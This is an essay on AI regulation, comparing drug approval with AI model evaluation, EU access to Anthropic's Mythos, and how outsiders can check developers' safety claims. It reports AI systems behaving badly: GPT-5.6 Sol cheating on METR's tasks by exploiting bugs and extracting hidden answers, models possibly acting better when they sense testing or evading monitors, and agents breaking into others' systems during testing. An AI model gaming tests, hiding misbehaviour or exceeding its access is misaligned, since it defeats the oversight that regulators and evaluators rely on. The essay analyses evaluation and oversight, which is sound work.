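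The argument about delay is weaker than it looks. The writers compare the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last, but the first figure covers the whole path from discovery to approval, and the FDA's review now usually takes less than a year. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval rules comes from the experiments that precede the decision, and testing a model takes far less time than following patients for years. The propranolol delay also came long before the 1992 fee law gave the FDA deadlines, and Carpenter's earlier research suggests that the agency now has more to fear from deciding late than from deciding hastily. Someone waiting for a new model can keep using the last one, while a patient waiting for a new kind of drug may have nothing comparable to take. The worry about small developers is harder to answer, because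 the cost of drug approval does favour companies that can afford it.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed binding rules for AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had previously supported laws that make developers disclose their tests, such as California's, because nobody knew which dangers would appear first and a stricter law might have aimed at the wrong ones. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough, mainly because Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Carpenter and Ezell suggested a similar order, with disclosure first and a veto later.

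Amodei's template is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects, would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if it found an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The law would also need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei doesn't want drug regulators' caution everywhere, and in the same essay he asks the FDA and the EMA to prepare faster routes for medicines that AI helps to discover.

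According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the proposal was sure to bring new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The computing threshold would spare small developers but not a well-funded newcomer. Aviation offers a warning about letting companies test their own products. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional inquiry later found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight-control software from the agency. Amodei's list doesn't mention publishing the testers' findings. A law based on it could give officials a much better file than they have now and still leave outsiders relying on the developer's system card.

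### Where the comparison with a drug fails

The heart tablet on sale in 2030 will contain the same molecule that the company tested. An AI model is less stable, because its developer can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter what it is able to do. A model that fails to break into a test network when it can only write out instructions might succeed on the tenth attempt if it is connected to a program that runs them and returns the error messages. Other companies that build products on the model can make similar changes, usually with less expertise and less information about how the developer trained it. Carpenter and Ezell add that this makes evidence hard to combine. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of people who took the same drug, but two products built on one model may behave quite differently.

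Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem, because companies often change how they make a drug, or want to sell it for another disease, and then have to file again. The EU code similarly requires developers to update their Model Reports. Because a model's weights are a computer file, a regulator with a copy, or just a digital fingerprint of one, can confirm exactly which version the tests covered. This is harder with a medicine grown in living cells. But a regulator can't predict from this what the developer's customers will do with the model.

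The tests are a more serious difficulty. Before the heart tablet's trials begin, the company and the FDA can agree on what counts as a heart attack, but there is no agreed measure of how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Testers can miss a danger because nobody thought of it. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests of financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices.

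Large numbers of tests in an AI evaluation help less than large numbers of patients in a drug trial. If a model refused all 400 dangerous requests that testers put to it, they could be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 1 in 130 requests of that kind. If none of the 1,000 people taking the heart tablet had liver failure, the same method would put the risk below about 1 in 330. But the people in the trial were broadly like those who will later take the tablet, while the 400 requests may be nothing like those of a determined attacker, who can keep rewording a request until one version works.

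The FDA also sends inspectors to clinics to check how they ran a trial. No agency does this routinely for AI tests, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that developers may not write down some of their internal testing. They contrast this with banking, where American agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners.

But drug oversight is patchier than this comparison suggests. When the FDA approved a set of new drugs in 2008, companies committed to 85 further studies, and by 2013 they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Drug regulators also argue about measures, as they did over whether removing amyloid helps people with Alzheimer's. An AI regulator could start by sending staff to watch a developer run its tests, even before anyone agrees on the best measure of danger.

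Unlike a drug, an AI model may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an implausibly neat scenario, and behave better than it would with real users. Carpenter and Ezell mention the concern that training might encourage this, since a model could learn to be careful only in situations where its trainers look for bad behaviour. Volkswagen deliberately built similar behaviour into its diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads. AI testers can likewise make their scenarios resemble ordinary use and keep monitoring models after release. They can also examine a model's internal workings instead of its answers, though in 2024 it was unclear how much this could reveal about large models.

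AI regulators also have a reason for secrecy that drug regulators don't. Publishing the protocol of a heart trial doesn't change how patients' hearts respond to the drug. But if a developer's test questions appear online, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model could then score well by remembering the answers. This is a good reason to keep questions confidential while testers still use them, but it doesn't justify withholding them after the test is retired, or withholding the scores at any time.

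A ten-month review like the FDA's would also be too slow for AI, because a developer may release a model within weeks of finishing its tests and replace it within about a year. A regulator would have to work much faster or be able to act after release, which may be why Amodei wants a power to reverse releases as well as block them. Developers sometimes delay a wide release themselves. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and said that such models needed stronger safeguards before a wide release. A regulator could run its own tests during a limited release like that, but only if it were among the first to get the model.

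In many places, nobody outside the company decides whether it may release a model. The FDA's published review explains the FDA's decision, but a system card explains the developer's own decision, and there is no official reasoning to compare it with. People who want regulators to publish files after the decision therefore have no official decision to tie publication to. Publication could be tied to the release date instead, as it is for California's transparency reports. But that wouldn't require an official to write down an opinion, and Turner and colleagues could expose the bias in antidepressant articles only because the FDA had recorded its judgment of each trial. Amodei's proposal would produce official decisions, including refusals. A developer whose model the government blocked would probably want to keep the reasons secret, as most drug companies did with their rejection letters.

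### Findings that stay dangerous

Some pages in an AI file carry an information hazard, a risk from true information getting out. The clearest example would be a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a virus spread more easily. Many drug files can be published after a delay because trial data lose their commercial value with time. A rival gains most from the heart tablet's study reports in the first few years, and very little once generic copies are on sale. Delay doesn't work for the hazardous pages of an AI file, because the virus instructions would be as dangerous in twenty years as today, and perhaps more so if laboratory equipment gets cheaper.

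Other hazards do expire. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the transcript is dangerous until the browser's maker fixes the flaw and users install the update. A trick for getting past a model's safeguards becomes much less useful once the developer blocks it or withdraws the model. Much of an evaluation file would not help an attacker at all, including how many questions the testers asked, who marked the answers and how the developer decided that the result was acceptable. Scores are harder to judge, since an attacker could use a high score on virus questions to choose which model to try.

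Biologists have already found it hard to decide which details are too dangerous to publish. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out key details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Three months later the board reviewed revised versions of the two papers and recommended publishing both, though its members, who had read them in full, split 12 to 6 on one.

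A developer has an incentive to describe an embarrassing result as dangerous. The EMA deals with a similar temptation by making drug companies justify each commercial redaction, and an AI regulator could require the same for material withheld as hazardous. Some justifications would have to stay confidential, because explaining why a passage is dangerous can reveal its contents. Outsiders would then depend on an official who knew enough virology to reject a bad justification. That is a reason to let a few vetted experts from outside the regulator read the hazardous pages too.

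Officials who hold such material must also protect it. When the European Commission was discussing access to powerful AI models in May 2026, journalists asked how it would keep the models out of the wrong hands. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave no details, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### Where an AI model is easier to check

An AI file usually contains no patient data, so privacy is rarely an obstacle to publication. In drug study reports, privacy accounts for most redactions and helps keep participant-level data closed. The nearest equivalent to that data in an AI file is the transcript of each attempt, which records how a program answered testers' questions. Transcripts involve no participants who were promised confidentiality, so a regulator could publish them unredacted, except where they cover hazardous subjects or questions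 still in use. Outsiders could then examine the evidence in more detail than they can for almost any drug.

Some AI evaluations do raise privacy concerns. Studies that test whether a model helps volunteers with laboratory tasks are one example, since those volunteers have the same claim to privacy as patients. Monitoring after release involves users' conversations, which can be as personal as medical notes.

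Outsiders could also correct scoring mistakes. Researchers reanalysing Study 329 had to read patients' forms through the company's own system to find side effects filed under the wrong heading, and they got through only some of the forms. Anyone with a set of AI transcripts can search all of them and rescore each attempt. If the developer's scoring program counted a half-finished cyberattack as a failure, a reader can see how far the model got and decide whether that score was reasonable.

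The larger advantage is that a regulator can repeat an AI evaluation itself. Repeating a heart trial would take years, so the FDA reanalyses the company's data instead. With access to an AI model, officials can run the same 400 tasks on an identical copy within days. They can also run 4,000 tasks, reword the questions to check that the model hasn't memorised the answers, or switch off the safeguards to see what the model could do without them. They can test whether a safeguard works by comparing copies of the model that differ only in that safeguard, without needing a placebo group.

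Missing data would also cause fewer disputes in an AI evaluation. The Diclectin analysts got different answers partly because some women had left the trial and nobody could later find out how they felt on the last day. If 30 of 400 AI tests crash halfway through, the tester can rerun them.

Repeating a test won't always give the same number, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model succeeds 10% of the time on average, two honest testers who each make 100 attempts could easily report 7% and 13%. Results also depend on the tools and instructions the model is given, so a regulator who leaves out a tool that the developer used may conclude that the model is safer than it is. For others to check its results, the developer has to disclose its exact set-up, just as a drug company has to describe its statistical methods. Long tasks can also be expensive to repeat, though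 far cheaper than a clinical trial.

An AI regulator would also have few companies to watch, for now. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval rules may work best in an industry with few firms, and the cost of training frontier models has kept the number of developers low. Training also uses so much computing power that data centre owners could notice an unannounced model. Both advantages could shrink if training gets cheaper or developers move to countries with looser rules.

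A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone at once, while a drug company has to recall its product from pharmacies and people's homes, which takes much longer. A power to reverse a release is therefore more practical for AI than for drugs. That power is of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone may have kept a copy.

Officials can do almost none of this without access to the model, and in 2026 the EU spent months seeking access to one.

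### The EU's wait for Claude Mythos

Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. Its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers did. The members were mostly American companies, and Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* names Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan among those with access. The UK AI Security Institute had tested the model before its release, but EU authorities had not, and the Commission couldn't compel a developer to let them test a model until August. The European Commission points out that the AI Office had been talking to developers about compliance since the previous year, but those talks didn't give the office access to a model for testing.

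In early May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and staff of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder reports that the Commission had by then held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, and that Regnier avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the Commission had not worked out which of its bodies would use OpenAI's model.

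At the end of May, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for Mythos. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, and the two sides then had to agree on terms. Mediafax reports that one question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while ENISA used the model. Drug regulators don't face this problem, because a company can't watch officials read its dossier. A developer that hosts its own model may be able to see every question a regulator asks, and could learn from them what worries the regulator.

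On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The government later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unsettled, so the EU needed approval from both Anthropic and the US government.

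On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1, and that the British institute didn't either, according to a person familiar with the matter. ENISA could probably repeat many of Anthropic's tests within days, but its results would describe an outdated version.

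Anthropic had no duty to hand over the model in April, it had safety reasons for limiting access, and it did not choose the American order, so it was not simply hiding a file from its regulator. ENISA also wanted Mythos partly to protect European networks, a different purpose from checking the claims in a system card. But the delay shows what happens when a regulator has no right to see the product. If the maker of the heart tablet withheld its trial data for five months, the FDA would not approve the tablet, and the company would bear the cost of the delay. Anthropic, however, could keep supplying Mythos to its chosen partners while the EU waited.

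Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand access to models, and a developer that blocks an evaluation can be fined for that alone, as The Next Web reports. The AI Act's *Article 92* requires the office to consult a board of national representatives first. ENISA got Mythos more than five weeks after the power took effect, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and didn't mention a formal demand.

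According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an official told AFP anonymously in October that delays like the one over Mythos could happen again despite the new power. The same official admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. AFP put the AI Office's staff at about 125, fewer than the 140 or more that Virkkunen reported in June, though the two figures may count different people.

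Lawmakers also disagree with the Commission about when the rules begin to apply. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, and three colleagues say the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. Regnier replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The timing matters because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. If the lawmakers are right, the file on a model could contain the least information about the period when the model did the most damage.

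In November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies further questions about how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture, partly because developers don't always know what their own agents are doing. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That weakens officials' reassurance in the summer that both developers had told them about the break-ins before going public.

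Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. An investigation would give it an obvious opportunity to test the models itself, although another American export order could still prevent it from getting access to the newest ones.

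## What an outsider can verify under each arrangement

If the Commission tests the newest models itself, its officials will learn things that the public won't. The sceptical reader of the heart tablet's file asked whether the account was complete, the arithmetic was right, another analysis would change the answer, and a new test would give the same result. She could ask an AI developer the same questions, but how likely she is to answer them depends on what she gets to read.

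An outsider may get only a summary. She may instead get papers in which the developer and an independent tester each set out the evidence, much as companies and FDA staff do before an advisory committee meets. She may get a redacted file that still contains most of the results, or a summary while an official auditor reads the complete file in confidence. What she can verify also depends on the kind of claim, as three examples from 2026 show.

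### A time horizon that depends on cheating

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

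Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model tested in the same set-up.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If those attempts count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. If METR leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, but METR then has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end.

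The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose ten of the tasks would each take a skilled person eight hours, and the model solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if the tester drops those attempts. A rate of 40% suggests a time horizon below eight hours, while 57% or 70% suggests one above it.

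A public summary could have reported only "11.3 hours" or only "270 hours" without containing a false number. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have ranked Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, without knowing that Sol cheated or that METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. A reader who saw only "270 hours" might have panicked.

The 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum either. METR can only mark down the cheating it detects, so any it missed still counts as success. But Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. METR gave all three estimates, so readers can see how much the analysis matters, but they can't check the arithmetic because the post doesn't include the individual attempts. They could if METR published a spreadsheet listing each attempt's task length, result and whether it was flagged for cheating, which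 wouldn't reveal any questions. Disputing a flag would still require the transcript.

METR doesn't think Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it reaches the level of self-improvement that OpenAI calls Critical. Because METR didn't trust its own measurement, it based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in what models can do. An outsider who accepted every number in the post would still need those scores to check the conclusion.

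A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI to approve the post. METR says they had informally agreed that OpenAI would look only for secrets, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Even a complete file couldn't always show whether a model was hiding misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If a later model seems to misbehave much less, it may have improved, or it may have become better at avoiding detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release isn't enough to determine which, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. An official auditor might get that access, but the public won't.

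### A laboratory trial with two honest summaries

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the steps of building a virus, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

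The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

Anyone with the paper can confirm those percentages and redo the statistical test. If AI had made no difference, at least four of the nine successful people would have been in the AI group about 76% of the time by chance, which matches the published p-value of 0.759. The reader can also see how little evidence there is, since two more people finishing in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the other group's.

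An outside reader can reanalyze the cell-growing task, in which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. The researchers committed before the trial to a one-sided test, which checks only whether AI helped, and got a p-value of 0.059. The more common two-sided test, which also allows for AI making things worse, gives roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the one-sided p-value was 0.025, and a two-sided test would roughly double it, to about the usual threshold of 0.05. Whether the result is significant therefore depends on which participants and which test the reader chooses. Dropouts are less of a worry than in the Diclectin trial because almost equal numbers fell short on attendance, 13 in the AI group and 12 in the other.

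The reader can't recompute the paper's best-known positive result, an estimate that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimate comes from a statistical model that the researchers later fitted to all five tasks together because so few people finished. The model allows for differences in skill between people, so fitting it requires each person's result on each task, which group totals don't show.

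The researchers published their analysis code, but their data statement lists only the registered plans, not participant-level data. To rerun the main model, an outsider would need 153 rows of data, each with a participant code, a group label and five pass-or-fail marks. The rows would contain no names, ages or conversations with the AI, so the privacy risk would be small.

Someone writing a one-line summary could truthfully report that AI didn't significantly help novices, or that the best estimate is a 1.4-fold improvement, but either would mislead. The trial was planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, so it was too small for the much lower rates it found. According to the paper, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit from AI, and a reader needs the full paper to see that.

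The main result also depends on a pass mark that the researchers changed after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group. They lowered the mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original, and set it to match what their own staff could achieve. They explained that they had given participants too little material to reach the old mark. The reason is plausible, but without the records an outsider can't tell how many of the nine successes would have passed under the original mark.

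A new trial would be the best check, but it would need another laboratory, about 150 volunteers and two months. Its results could also differ simply because the models had changed. Participants in the original trial received new models partway through, and the versions they used had no safety classifiers (programs that screen out dangerous requests), so an exact repeat would need the developers' help.

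### A verdict on novel weapons

The hardest claim to check comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September. Anthropic concludes that the model doesn't reach CB-2, the threshold for helping to make novel chemical and biological weapons, though it treats the model as able to help make known ones (CB-1). In the executive summary, Anthropic supports its CB-2 conclusion mainly by comparing the model with an earlier one, Mythos 5.1, which it had also judged to fall short of that threshold.

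| What Anthropic tells readers in the executive summary | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests | That the tests would have detected a larger difference |
| It still has several weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 | That better instructions or tools wouldn't overcome them |
| These weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce experts | That the people who judged this were qualified, and where they drew the line |
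| It has the same extra biological safeguards as Fable 5.1 | That the safeguards would stop a determined user |

An argument of this kind depends on the earlier verdict being right, and Anthropic had some uncertainty about Mythos 5.1. Small increases can also add up. If each of five successive models were 5% more capable than the one before, the last would be 28% more capable than the original model, even though each comparison had found only a modest change. Anthropic could detect the total increase by also comparing each model with a fixed reference.

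Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on an updated threshold for novel weapons. Anyone comparing verdicts from before and after the change needs the old and new wording to tell whether a different verdict comes from the definition or the model.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before its release. METR (2026) examined only whether Opus 5.5 could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and says its work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Readers who see only the announcement might also assume that outside testers had confirmed the weapons verdict.

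Repeating the tests would be difficult even for someone with access to the model. MCNAIR, an outside group that assessed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the verdict on the model depended on tests that require a lot of human work. If specialists work with a model for days and then judge its ideas, a second team may disagree with the first for reasons unrelated to the model.

Anthropic could still publish non-hazardous details of such tests, including the number of specialists, their fields, the hours they spent, the marking scale and the spread of their scores. If all eight specialists on a panel thought a model fell short, readers could be fairly confident in the verdict. Readers would also want to know if the split was five to three, which would produce the same verdict in the executive summary.

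### The four arrangements compared

The table shows how far each arrangement would let someone outside the company carry out the four checks on these claims. In the last row, the auditor does the checking and the public has to rely on the auditor's report.

| Arrangement | Is the account complete? | Is the arithmetic right? | Does another analysis change the answer? | Does a new test agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
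| Summary only | No way to tell | Only where it gives counts | No way to tell | Only rough imitations, on a released model |
| Committee-style papers | Partly, if the independent tester points out gaps | Lab trial's main result: yes. Time horizon and weapons: no | Readers see the analyses that the two sides chose to report, and where they disagree | Lab trial: possible with the protocol, but slow |
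| Redacted file | Better, if the developer marks its cuts, but unreported tests stay hidden | Time horizon and lab trial's main result: yes. Weapons: the scores only | Time horizon: yes. Lab trial: fully only with the 153 records. Weapons: partly | Time horizon: yes, once the tasks are public. Weapons: no |
| Confidential file with an official audit | Auditor can look for missing tests | Auditor can recompute all three | Auditor can reanalyse all three | Auditor can rerun the tests, given the model and enough staff |

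Many readers see even less than a system card. Anthropic (2026) condenses its system cards into short tables on its Transparency Hub website, where the entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 refers readers to the card for test scores. These summaries are reasonable for customers in a hurry, but they leave out information a sceptic would need.

Committee-style papers let outsiders verify more than their length suggests, as the statisticians' dissent on aducanumab showed. METR's post on Sol is close to such a paper, and it disclosed the cheating problem without publishing any transcripts. But readers see only the alternative scoring rules METR thought of. With a redacted file, anyone could try another, such as counting an attempt as cheating only if the shortcut changed the final answer.

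The redacted file is most useful for checking the time horizon and least useful for checking the weapons verdict, because a careful official would black out the passages that would settle the weapons question. An audit is most useful for the weapons verdict, but it would add much less for the time horizon, since METR could publish nearly everything an outsider needs.

### Safeguards that leave the content confidential

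Four safeguards could help outsiders without releasing what a developer withholds.

Registration before testing mainly helps with completeness. A developer would tell a regulator or a public registry which tests it planned to run, how many attempts it would make, how it would score them and what result would count as dangerous, without revealing the questions. Readers could then see if a planned test went unreported. EFSA requires companies to notify it of studies before they begin for the same reason. Registration also helps a little with alternative analyses, as a published trial protocol does for drugs. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it started, so readers can compare the original plan with the later changes to the pass mark and the statistical test.

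The researchers also registered their random draw. They fixed in advance the times at which they would take random numbers from a public service run by the US standards agency, so that nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result. AI developers could use the same method for the EU code's random samples of transcripts. The AI Office currently has to trust that the five examples in a Model Report are random.

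Registration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug company can hardly run a trial of 2,000 patients in secret, but a developer can run a test overnight, look at the score and then decide whether to register it. An outside tester who withheld the questions until the registered date would largely prevent this. Registration also can't show that the planned analysis was a good one. METR had decided to count cheating as failure before it tested Sol, and it still didn't trust the result.

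A list of redactions with reasons, which California's SB 53 already requires in general terms, helps an outsider judge how complete a particular document is. An entry might read "two paragraphs removed, describes a hazardous method" or "twelve questions removed, still in use". The reader can see how much is missing and where, but she can't verify the reasons, though a vetted expert could check a few entries at random. The list wouldn't reveal a test that the developer never wrote up, and it wouldn't help anyone check the arithmetic.

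Penalties for false statements make calculations based on a developer's numbers more reliable, because they give the developer a reason to report those numbers correctly. They also discourage false claims that an account is complete. But with California's maximum fine of $1 million and, say, a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine for lying would be only $50,000.

Penalties for false statements work better for some claims than for others. A prosecutor could use the test records to disprove "the model refused all 400 requests". It would be very hard to disprove Anthropic's statement that a model's weaknesses "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise", since that is a judgment people can hold in good faith. A developer worried about fines might therefore publish fewer numbers and more judgments. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by specifying figures that every developer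 has to report, such as the number of attempts and successes in each registered test.

The fourth safeguard is a signed statement from the regulator of what it checked. It can support any of the four checks that the regulator actually made. Readers would learn almost nothing from "The office has reviewed the Model Report." A useful statement would identify the exact version of the model, list the tests the officials reran, and give both the developer's results and the regulator's. For example, it might report that the office repeated 400 tasks and counted 38 successes where the developer had counted 41, and that it did not examine the biological tests.

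METR's summary on Opus 5.5 has some of these qualities. METR names the two claims it tried to assess, both about the speed of AI research, and says it had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It also discloses that it worked under an unpaid agreement, that Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and that METR signed off on the final text. A regulator should keep tighter control of its wording. The developer could ask it to remove secrets, as drug companies ask the FDA, but the regulator would decide.

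Of these safeguards, only a signed statement would let readers know whether anyone outside Anthropic had tested the weapons verdict. Its value would depend on whether the regulator had biologists able to challenge the company's specialists, and whether it would publish any disagreement without revealing the method.
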